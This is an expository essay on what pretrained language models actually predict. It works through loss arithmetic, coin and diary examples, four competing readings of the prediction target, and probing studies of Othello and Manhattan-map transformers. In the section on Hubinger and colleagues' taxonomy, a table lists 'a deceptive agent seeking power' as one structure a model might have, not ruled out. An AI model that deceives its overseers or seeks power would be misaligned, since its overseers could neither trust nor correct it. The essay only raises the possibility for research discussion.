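# What a pretrained language model is predicting: the world, its training text, or the process that collected it

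## How a text predictor is trained, and what the training rewards

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Developers build one by running an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to what the writers wrote next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start this way and are then trained further to act as assistants.

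A text predictor is trained on text that is mostly about something, and that people wrote, published and collected before it reached the network. It could be predicting events in the world, more text of the same sort, what one particular way of gathering text would turn up, or the output of whichever data source best fits the words so far. The training procedure only partly settles which of these it predicts.

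### Tokens and strings

Models work on tokens, fixed chunks of characters that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The open model OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that each covers 4.79 characters of web text on average. The splits between tokens can fall in odd places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* of "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K, making the Ds harder to count.

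A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to any whole string, because the steps multiply:

p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The equation is exact, because any distribution over whole documents can be broken into next-token probabilities in this way. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore be a perfect model of documents, so "it only predicts the next word" describes a smaller limitation than it seems to.

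Limited computation can prevent a model from predicting text that was easy to generate. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily generate true sentences of this form by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that predicts from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it, which it can't do if the number is large enough.

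### What a prediction costs

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The average of these scores over every position is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, which is measured in nats.

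Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "really" after "I", then 0.2 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate". The losses are 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00 nats, which average 2.84 and sum to 8.52. That sum is also the negative logarithm of the product of the three probabilities, so scoring token by token is equivalent to scoring the whole sentence.

The loss on a token is close to zero if the model assigned it a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Ranking the correct token first does not reduce the loss any further.

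Now take a fair coin. Half the tosses come up heads, but 70% of the sentences that people write about it report heads, because of some bias in what they bother to write down. Every sentence reads "The coin landed on" and then the outcome, so only the last token is in doubt. A model that gives heads the probability q pays, on average,

cost(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to heads | Average cost per sentence (nats) |
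|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 0.7, where the slope of the formula is zero. A model that gives the coin's true frequency has a loss 0.08 nats per sentence higher. Because training checks predictions against the sentences and not against tosses of the coin, it will move the model from the coin's true frequency towards the frequency in the sentences.

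The same thing holds in general. Write p for the training distribution, meaning the probability distribution over strings from which the training text can be treated as a sample, and q for the model. Then

loss(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this as a proposition, which is proved by adding and subtracting log p inside the average. H(p) is the entropy of the text, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because writers could have written something else. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with q when the text comes from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree. Training can't change H(p), so the loss is lowest when the model matches the training distribution. For the coin sentences, H(p) is 0.61, and a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.08.

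No real model achieves a perfect match. Kalai and colleagues note that this would take a prohibitive amount of data, and the factoring example shows that data isn't the only obstacle. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so it is also hard to say how far off current models are. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on that entropy. Scheibner and colleagues measured this bound on web text with four small models and found it still falling slowly after roughly 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau.

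Changes in the loss are easier to interpret than its level. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of the loss of its base models (those with no training beyond next-token prediction) on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line to that record and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The entropy of a fixed sample doesn't change, so the whole decline is a fall in divergence. The models are getting closer to the distribution of that code, and since early 2026 they have done so about seven times faster than before.

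Cao and Vempala proved that, under their assumptions, a model with a low average loss doesn't go badly wrong over longer stretches of text. They consider a test for distinguishing real continuations from the model's, given a passage from the training distribution and the k tokens that follow. If such a test succeeds, one can use it to reweight the model's outputs and get a model with a lower loss. So if a model is trained to its minimum loss, and a slightly bigger model trained the same way barely improves on it, no test of limited size can do much better than chance. The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers now in use, and assumes that training finds the true minimum for each size. Its guarantee is an average over openings from the training distribution and doesn't extend to other openings.

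### Sentences, events and best answers

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use a coin to distinguish three distributions that people want from a language model, and argue that researchers keep mistaking one for another. The completion distribution is over sentences, and gives how often text like the prompt would go on to say "heads". The distribution of events gives how often the coin lands heads. The response distribution is over the answers produced when the aim is to give the single best one.

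Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and writers report every head but only three in seven tails (the same habit that makes 70% of the reports about a fair coin say heads). Heads then has probability 60% in the event distribution and 78% in the sentence distribution. Someone trying to guess right should say heads 100% of the time, because the coin favours heads. A model can give only one of these three numbers as the probability that the next token is "heads", and cross-entropy training on the sentences pushes that probability toward 78%.

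The sentence and event distributions coincide only if the training text consists of faithful reports that appear as often as the events they describe. Wagner and Abend don't expect this to happen outside toy settings. They also acknowledge that they simplify by treating the training text as coming from one stable distribution, even though language keeps changing. The formula above makes the same simplification.

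Real models lean towards heads. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried 50 phrasings similar to "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model they tested put more than half its probability on heads. Wagner and Abend attribute this to "heads" being the more common word in the training text. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues note that some vocabularies have no single token for "tails", which suggests that the word was too rare to be given one.

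Wagner and Abend's distinction between sentences and best answers also affects how to read experiments. They discuss two prompts from earlier work. The first, "The keys to the cabinet", is text to continue, so the probability of "are" should roughly match how often writers use it there. The second asks for a judgement about which word is most likely to come next, so if "are" is the most common continuation, its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend argue, rightly it seems, that the two probabilities should differ, although the earlier researchers had treated a gap between them as a defect in the model.

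### Prompts as conditions

A prompt is the opening of a string, and the probabilities a model gives after it are conditional ones:

p(continuation | prompt) = p(prompt and continuation) / p(prompt)

If a model matched its training distribution, prompting it would mean keeping only the documents that contain the prompt and looking at how they continue. The prompt changes the prediction by changing how probable each kind of document is, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new probability of each kind of document (the posterior) is its probability before seeing the prompt (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the prompt in that kind of document (the likelihood), rescaled so that the results sum to one.

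Go back to the fair coin, and say the sentences about it come from two places. Stories supply 80% of them and report heads 75% of the time. Lab records supply 20% and report heads half the time. Together that makes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, as before. Now the prompt opens with a date, as 60% of the lab passages do and only 5% of the story passages:

- Lab record: prior 0.2 × likelihood 0.6 = 0.12
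- Story: prior 0.8 × likelihood 0.05 = 0.04
- Posterior for a lab record: 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75

The probability of heads is now 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.56. It has moved most of the way to the coin's true frequency because the date, though unrelated to the coin, is evidence about who is writing.

Evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that trained models partly behave like this. When the prompt opened with a statement that the coin lands heads a given percentage of the time, models without assistant training still gave heads roughly 60–80% of the time, almost regardless of the percentage stated. That is a failure even at matching text, since writers who have just said that a coin nearly always lands tails presumably go on to report tails. Larger models were no better, though the largest in that comparison had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

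Sample flips in the prompt improved the models' predictions much more than descriptions of the coin did. Three flips helped noticeably, and a hundred removed most of the error. The models' initial probabilities were off, but they updated them roughly correctly. In one test, the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a run of 100 flips, and the models' probabilities followed a Bayesian calculation that gives older flips somewhat less weight.

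The ratio above is also defined only if p(prompt) is greater than zero. If the training distribution would never produce the prompt, the conditional probability is undefined, and the model's output on that prompt doesn't affect the loss. The network still outputs next-token probabilities for such prompts, and much of the disagreement about what models predict is about those probabilities.

### Base models and assistants

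A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token of collected text. The products most people use have also been through post-training, and the results about minimum loss don't carry over to them unchanged.

A prompt alone can make a base model act as a crude assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an early method that places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that a helpful reply becomes the probable continuation. They call this conditioning "in the sense of probability distributions", and the model is still a text predictor.

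Post-training changes the parameters and shifts the target from what people write towards the best answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the cross-entropy loss but replace the web text with example responses that they like, so a different distribution minimises the loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they replace the loss with a score that is a proxy for people's preferences. Wagner and Abend point out that maximising such a score would put all the probability on the top-scoring response, which is why developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

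The shift is visible in calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often things turn out that way. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models should be calibrated. If a model gave too much total probability to the strings it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss, so a model at its minimum loss can't have this error. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, in which the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy well, and contrast them with the plots after reinforcement learning. Wagner and Abend object to expecting this sort of calibration at all, because if the goal is to be right, a system that gives its best answer a 60% probability should give that answer every time. This is a good objection for assistants, but Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument for base models,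 because the loss rewards matching frequencies.

A language model can state one probability and sample with a very different one. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small assistant model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked it to draw an outcome. It produced heads with probability 0.678. Across five common families of distribution, it could state the right family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets, but this was the easy part, since the prompt had supplied them. Larger assistant models sampled no better.

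Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already produce, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are even partly right, what the base model predicts still matters a good deal after post-training. The base model is also the simpler case, with a single loss whose minimum is known, so from here on "model" means a base model unless stated otherwise.

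## Four things a predictor could be predicting

Training text comes out of two steps: something happens, and then people write about it, publish it and collect it. Let w stand for a state of the world, meaning whatever lies behind a document: what happened, when, and who was there to write about it. Let C stand for the collection process, meaning everything that turns states of the world into training tokens, from writing and publishing to crawling, filtering and tokenising. The training distribution is then

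p(text) = Σ_w p(w) × p(text | w, C)

The probability of a text is a sum over all states of the world, where each state contributes how often it occurs multiplied by the chance that the collection process turns it into that text.

The fair coin lands heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. Writers report every head but only three in seven tails. A toss therefore produces a sentence about heads with probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, a sentence about tails with probability 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.21, and no text with probability 0.29. Among the tosses that produce text, the share of heads is 0.50 / 0.71, or 70%.

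### The four readings

The world reading is the view that the model predicts events and facts and expresses those predictions as text. On text unlike its training data, such a model would keep p(w), including the probabilities of states that no training document came from. It would treat the prompt as a true description, narrow p(w) to the states that fit, and predict what happens in them without using C.

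On the corpus reading, the model predicts further samples from its training distribution, p(text), the left-hand side of the formula. On this reading, the right-hand side only explains where that distribution came from.

On the collection reading, the model predicts what one fixed collection process, C, would record, including from a world that differed from ours. It keeps p(text | w, C), the probability of a text given world state w and process C, for every w. The probabilities of the world states can change, while the writers, websites and filters work as before.

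On the matching-stream reading, the model predicts whichever data stream, of any origin, best fits the input so far. C is now one more unknown, and the model keeps only a prior over what C might be:

p(text) = Σ_C p(C) Σ_w p(w) × p(text | w, C)

The candidates for C could include the web crawl behind the training data, a laboratory instrument, or a program that prints random digits. Each new token shifts probability towards the candidates that gave it a high probability.

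Suppose someone swaps the fair coin after training for one that lands heads 20% of the time, and the prompt contains convincing evidence of the swap.

| Reading | What the model keeps | Probability of "heads" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| World | p(w) | 0.20 |
| Corpus | p(text) | Whatever usually follows such a notice in the old text |
| Collection | p(text \| w, C) | 0.37 |
| Matching-stream | A prior over C | 0.20 if the input looks like a complete log of tosses, 0.37 if it looks like the old writers |

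The 0.37 comes from applying the old reporting habit to the new coin: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7). The corpus row has no number because nobody had swapped the coin when the training text was written. A notice of a swap in that text would have come from a joke or a story, so the model should continue it as a joke or a story.

### Telling the corpus from the collection process

The corpus and collection readings are the easiest to confuse with each other, because they give the same predictions for every prompt the training distribution could produce. Applying Bayes' rule to the sum over states gives the same conditional probabilities as applying it to the total.

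Under the corpus reading, the model has learned one distribution over strings, while under the collection reading it has learned a mapping from the world to strings, which would give different strings if the world had been different. Many mappings fit the same strings. Suppose that in a second town the coin lands heads 70% of the time and writers report every toss. Its sentences have the same frequencies as the first town's, so no number of them would reveal which town they came from. But if both towns switched to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, reports of heads would fall to 37% in the first town and 20% in the second.

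*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls C the model's "camera". In this metaphor, the corpus reading is about the photographs the camera has taken, and the collection reading is about the camera itself, which someone could point at something else.

The image comes from an earlier thought experiment about a system that predicts the footage from a security camera in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing screen in front of the lens, the footage is the same as if the diamond were still there. A perfect predictor of the footage therefore makes the same prediction in both cases, even if its internal calculations distinguish them. The collection and world readings differ in the same way. On the collection reading, a prompt is an observation conditional, meaning that the model conditions on certain text having been recorded, which is weaker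 than conditioning on the text being true.

More than one camera can fit the same training data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on pages from certain years could have learned a camera that stops at the last of those years, or one that would go on to record later pages. The collection reading is therefore a family of readings, one for each way of extending C to cases that never came up in training.

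### Why the loss leaves the choice open

The argument that training doesn't settle the matter has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models that fit different readings can give the same probabilities to all text from the training distribution.
2. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text from that distribution.
3. So those models have the same loss, and the loss can't distinguish between them.

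The second premise follows from the definition of the loss as an average over the training distribution.

The first premise is false for the simplest version of the world reading because, as the coin sentences showed, a model that gives the true frequency of events has a higher loss than one that matches the text. The world reading is still possible if the model reproduces writers' habits on familiar text and switches to reporting events on unfamiliar text. The loss allows this, but it would be an odd result of training, which makes the world reading less plausible from the start. The premise is much easier to defend for the other three readings.

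*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) states the argument precisely. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would distinguish it from every alternative. Language models aren't identifiable when some prompts have zero probability in the training distribution, because two models can complete those prompts differently and still have identical losses, even with infinite data.

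One demonstration of this uses an artificial language with two rules: every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model could still obey the first rule by adding "bb", or it could continue the string in any other way.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language and gave it rule-breaking prompts eight letters long. It balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, and an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models, adding a training signal that encouraged balancing in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but balanced the letters at very different rates.

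If every string has some probability, the model with the lowest possible loss is unique, as Reizinger and colleagues accept. That condition arguably holds for the web, which contains nearly everything, so hardly any real prompt has a probability of exactly zero. But real models only get close to the minimum, which doesn't guarantee that they behave like the unique best model. Working with an idealised training distribution, Reizinger and colleagues proved that for any predictor that learns a task from examples in its prompt, there is another that gets the task wrong. The divergence between the two can be as small as one likes, provided the prompts are long enough.

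If the right probability of heads for the swapped coin is 0.37 and a model gives 0.70, the error adds an average of 0.23 nats to its loss on that sentence. If one document in a billion is about a swapped coin, the average loss per document rises by about 0.2 billionths of a nat, which will have almost no effect on training.

### Simplicity and architecture as tie-breakers

The conclusion is only about the loss. Training favors some models over others even when their losses are equal, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions sooner than others. A defender of any of the four readings can reply that the reading never relied on the loss alone, and that simplicity or the design of the network also helps determine which model training produces.

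Some mathematics supports the simplicity version. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects this length to the overall size of a network's weights. It finds that the ordinary penalty on large weights, which developers often apply during training, already acts as a strong preference for algorithmically simple solutions. If one reading corresponds to a much shorter program than the others, training should favour it.

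But program length depends on the programming language. A fixed camera takes few words to describe if "website" and "author" are basic terms. If the only basic terms are symbols and their frequencies, the distribution over strings may take fewer. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a related doubt about the idealised theory that inspired this argument, in which a predictor considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Any predictor that can actually be run, including a deep network, has to use a particular computable measure of length and make restrictive assumptions. The paper concludes that treating a network's bias as a stand-in for one universal preference for simplicity "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful".

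Training may well prefer simple models, but we can't use that to choose among the four readings until someone specifies which descriptions are short for this kind of network. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the simplest predictor would search over all possible data streams, but this is a guess about an ideal predictor rather than a measurement of a real one.

Work on planetary orbits shows how much an experiment's design can matter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits, and it learned to predict a planet's next position very well. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information, which they reasoned would reveal what it had learned about the world. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in terms of forces, but this one didn't. When they searched for a formula to fit its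 force predictions, they found a nonsensical law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) studied a simplified version of the same problem. The researchers first had to either give the model a smaller vocabulary or have it predict positions as plain numbers instead of tokens. They then varied the context length, which is the number of earlier positions the model can read. With long contexts, the model fitted an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did, but with a context of only two positions, it computed gravitational forces internally, as in Newton's theory. Two positions are enough because they give the planet's location and velocity, which are all one needs to apply Newton's laws.

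Kepler's and Newton's methods predict the same path for a single planet orbiting a star. When a second planet pulls on the first, their predictions differ, and only Newton's method still works. So a setting that doesn't look like a theory of astronomy determined which of the two theories the network learned.

The reply is correct that something breaks the tie, but this doesn't support any particular reading. The tiebreaker may be a detail of the design, and the answer could differ between models. Planetary motion is also a much cleaner problem than web text, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on the four readings in a large language model.

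### Who holds which view

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, gives the fullest defence of a position. It lists nine things that a language model might be internally and rules out four. The last column gives the nearest of this section's four readings, though the matches are rough.

| Possible internal structure | Ruled out? | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent minimising its cross-entropy loss | No | Corpus |
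| An agent maximising its accuracy over the long run | No | Depends on what counts as accurate |
| A deceptive agent seeking power | No | None, since prediction is a means to something else |
| A general inductor, which considers all possible data sources | No | Matching-stream |
| A predictive model of the world with fixed, physical cameras | No | Collection |
| A loose collection of heuristics | Yes | No single one |
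| A generative model of token transitions | Yes | Corpus |
| A simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans | Yes | Corpus, by way of its authors |
| An agent pursuing a proxy such as correct grammar | Yes | None |

They consider only models that perform at or above human level on other tasks, and their eliminations depend on this restriction. They drop the grammar-lover because a model that pursues a proxy eventually predicts worse than one that pursues prediction itself. They drop the token-transition model and the repertoire of humans because a good predictor has to model the world. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model of writers alone wouldn't predict text well. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events more crudely.

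This is a good argument about what a model needs to contain, but it weakens the corpus reading less than the table suggests. A network can contain a rich model of the world and use it only to match the training distribution. Modelling the world is then a means of predicting the text, and it is still an open question what the model keeps when the text changes.

Hubinger and colleagues use the phrase "predictive model of the world" for a model that outputs what its cameras would show, so even this phrase doesn't refer to the world reading. They want models to have fixed, physical cameras, mainly for safety reasons, but are much less sure that models do. They say they are quite uncertain about how a model gets from its understanding of the world to its predictions, and expect that only examining models' internals will settle it. Their description of a network that works backwards from text to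 hidden states of the world isn't meant literally. When a reader objected that this was a very strong claim, one of the researchers replied that it was a conceptual handle for thinking about how a predictor might work.

The simulator view, which spread among alignment researchers in 2022, starts instead from the text a model generates. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which builds on this view, credits it to the pseudonymous writer Janus. On this view, the trained network is something like a law of physics for text. The text so far is the state of a system, and each new token moves it one step forward in time. The characters and documents that develop under this law are called simulacra. A character can have goals even if the network has none.

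The more careful version of the simulator view makes no claim about the network's internals, though critics have sometimes taken the view to mean that the network runs a miniature Earth and reads the next word off it. On familiar text, the careful version amounts to the corpus reading, because training rewards a rule that reproduces the training distribution. But a law also applies to prompts that have never occurred, and many laws can fit the same sample of text. The simulator view therefore vividly describes the problem of new prompts but doesn't settle it.

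*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* leans towards the world reading. It describes language models as learning a "world prior", and prompts as selecting the worlds that have some property. In its example, a prompt announces an approaching asteroid and then introduces the last public broadcast before the impact. A powerful enough model would infer how society had changed by then and when communications would fail, and write the broadcast accordingly. The post considers whether the distribution behind text might differ fundamentally from the world, but says this probably won't matter much in practice. The coin example shows that the two can differ, so whether it matters depends on how large the difference is for a given subject.

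Johannes Treutlein, one of Hubinger's co-authors, more cautiously described what a model should be trained to do. According to the same post, he proposed that developers score the model only on text whose content doesn't depend on the model's predictions, such as text that people have already written. This makes the target much clearer but leaves open how the model should continue a new prompt. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Treutlein, examines one case of this gap. In historical data, the model's predictions never affected what happened, so the data fit equally well with a model that predicts the actual future and one that predicts a future in which nobody sees its predictions.

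### The view that there is no single answer

All these positions assume that one description covers the whole model, but a network could have learned thousands of separate tricks. Some might track facts, others word frequencies or the habits of particular websites, and nothing would ensure that they gave consistent predictions on a new prompt. The question of which of the four things the model predicts would then have no single answer.

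The orbit experiment is the best evidence for this among the work discussed so far. Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained on Othello and on simple lattice problems, and concluded that the models behaved as if they had learned task-specific heuristics that failed to generalise. The models had predicted accurately without needing a unified model of what they were predicting.

Hubinger and colleagues object that predicting people requires some optimisation, since people plan. That rules out a collection made only of shallow tricks, but a collection could include a planning routine. They also note that any version of the heuristics view has to allow for mechanisms as complex as induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The stronger counter-evidence is another planetary study, *From Kepler to Newton*, in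 which transformers did learn a coherent theory, Kepler's or Newton's, once the researchers had changed how the model handled positions. This kind of training therefore doesn't inevitably produce a bag of heuristics.

The safest version of the heuristics view of large language models is that different readings may fit the same model on different kinds of prompt. A model might fit the corpus reading on coin tosses and the collection reading on news reports, so an experiment on one kind of prompt doesn't establish which reading applies to another kind.

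## Evidence that predictors represent the world behind the text

People who think a language model is more than a collection of tricks usually argue that a hidden process, the world, produces text, and that nothing can predict the text well without keeping track of that process. They conclude that a good predictor has to model the world.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this intuition natural but not formal. But a predictor might do well without tracking any hidden process behind the text, or it might track a process much smaller than the world.

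### A diary and the weather

In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between unobserved states and produces symbols whose probabilities depend on the state. For example, the hidden state could be a town's weather, which is either wet or dry and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. A diarist in the town mentions an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry days, but never writes about the weather itself. A predictor reads the entries so far and predicts whether the next one will mention an umbrella.

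Start from even odds of rain, and say today's entry mentions an umbrella.

- Rain today: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89
- Rain tomorrow: 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.81
- A mention tomorrow: 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.67

A predictor could try to skip the weather and just count how often one mention follows another. That would work fairly well, but the latest entry isn't enough:

| Last two entries | Chance of rain today | Chance of a mention tomorrow |
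|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, umbrella | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| None, umbrella | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Umbrella, none | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| None, none | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Older entries also continue to matter a little. A predictor that kept a separate count for every possible history would need about a billion counts after 30 days. It could instead keep a single number, the current probability of rain, and update it with each entry. That number contains everything in the diary that bears on future entries. It is called a belief state, which means the probability of each hidden state given the text so far.

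Two histories can also lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues point out that a predictor that discarded the difference would predict those later tokens less well. For recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, a theorem shows that the best possible predictor must keep all such differences in that state. Transformers can look back at the whole prompt at every step, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, and experiments are needed to find out whether they track belief states.

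### Beliefs inside the network

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models with three to five states. For each possible input, they calculated the belief state of an ideal observer. They then fitted a linear regression, a kind of probe, to predict that belief state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the input.

In one of these processes, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the probe recovered the fractal from the activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It remained when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

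Another process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. As the theory predicts, the network represented distinctions that did not yet affect its next-token prediction.

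These probes showed that the information was present, but not how the network computed it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the computation for small transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, handles them all in parallel. The researchers found that attention adds a separate correction for each past token, which shrinks exponentially with the token's distance.

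In the umbrella diary, two mentions in a row would add 0.39 and 0.31 to the starting 0.5, giving a 120% chance of rain, whereas Bayes' rule gives 97%. The next stage of the network transforms these sums, and the final activations closely match the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention pattern from theory and then found it in the trained network, which is better evidence than a good probe score alone.

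Two studies from 2026 go beyond toy networks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues put the output of 40 hidden Markov models into the prompts of six open-source language models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also altered the activations that the probes had identified. Targeted edits left predictions about as good as the unaltered model's, while control edits made them much worse. The models therefore seem to use these representations.

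*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered a language model's writing through a ring of eight hidden states and trained a second model on the resulting documents. The second model's activations contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. A control model's activations matched those beliefs poorly but still revealed the current state better than chance, because ordinary text already contains the steered features.

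These studies are good evidence that transformers track hidden states. But the hidden process in each one has only a handful of states and no content beyond its effect on the tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether a network would recover something with its own structure.

### A board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's, and a game's transcript lists only the squares where they played. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such transcripts to predict legal moves, without ever giving it a board. A probe could still read the contents of each square from the network's activations, and when the researchers edited the board represented there, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

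Their probe was a small neural network, and simple linear probes did badly, so the probe might have been computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour. The earlier linear probes had failed because people had described the board in the wrong terms, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a network lacks some representation.

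Later work strengthened the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer transformer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) finds support for the hypothesis across seven model families.

But the model's representation of the board may be incomplete. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* took models trained on Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the full board. The predicted boards often had errors, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The models had recovered enough of the board to work out the next move. One would expect this of a predictor that never quite reaches the optimum, because squares that only matter many moves later contribute less to the loss.

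### A street map of Manhattan

The strongest case against world models came from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions based on taxi rides through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them. They trained some models on shortest routes, others on slightly perturbed shortest routes, and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal.

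Vafa and colleagues argued that checking whether a model's moves are legal is a weak test. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, a thousand rows and no winner, where a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

Their own test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route model 0.10. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's rides, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Forcing the shortest-route model to detour at 1% of turns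 also cut its share of valid rides from 99% to about two thirds.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They edited the activations to change the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to its destination. The model chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used random intersections for the edit.

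Even with a good map, the network can make illegal turns because it squeezes thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, where their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can be stronger and produce an illegal turn. This happens mostly when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map.

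Beckmann and colleagues also reran the test with two routes to one intersection. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that the model failed. Strengthening the position signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on rides with forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

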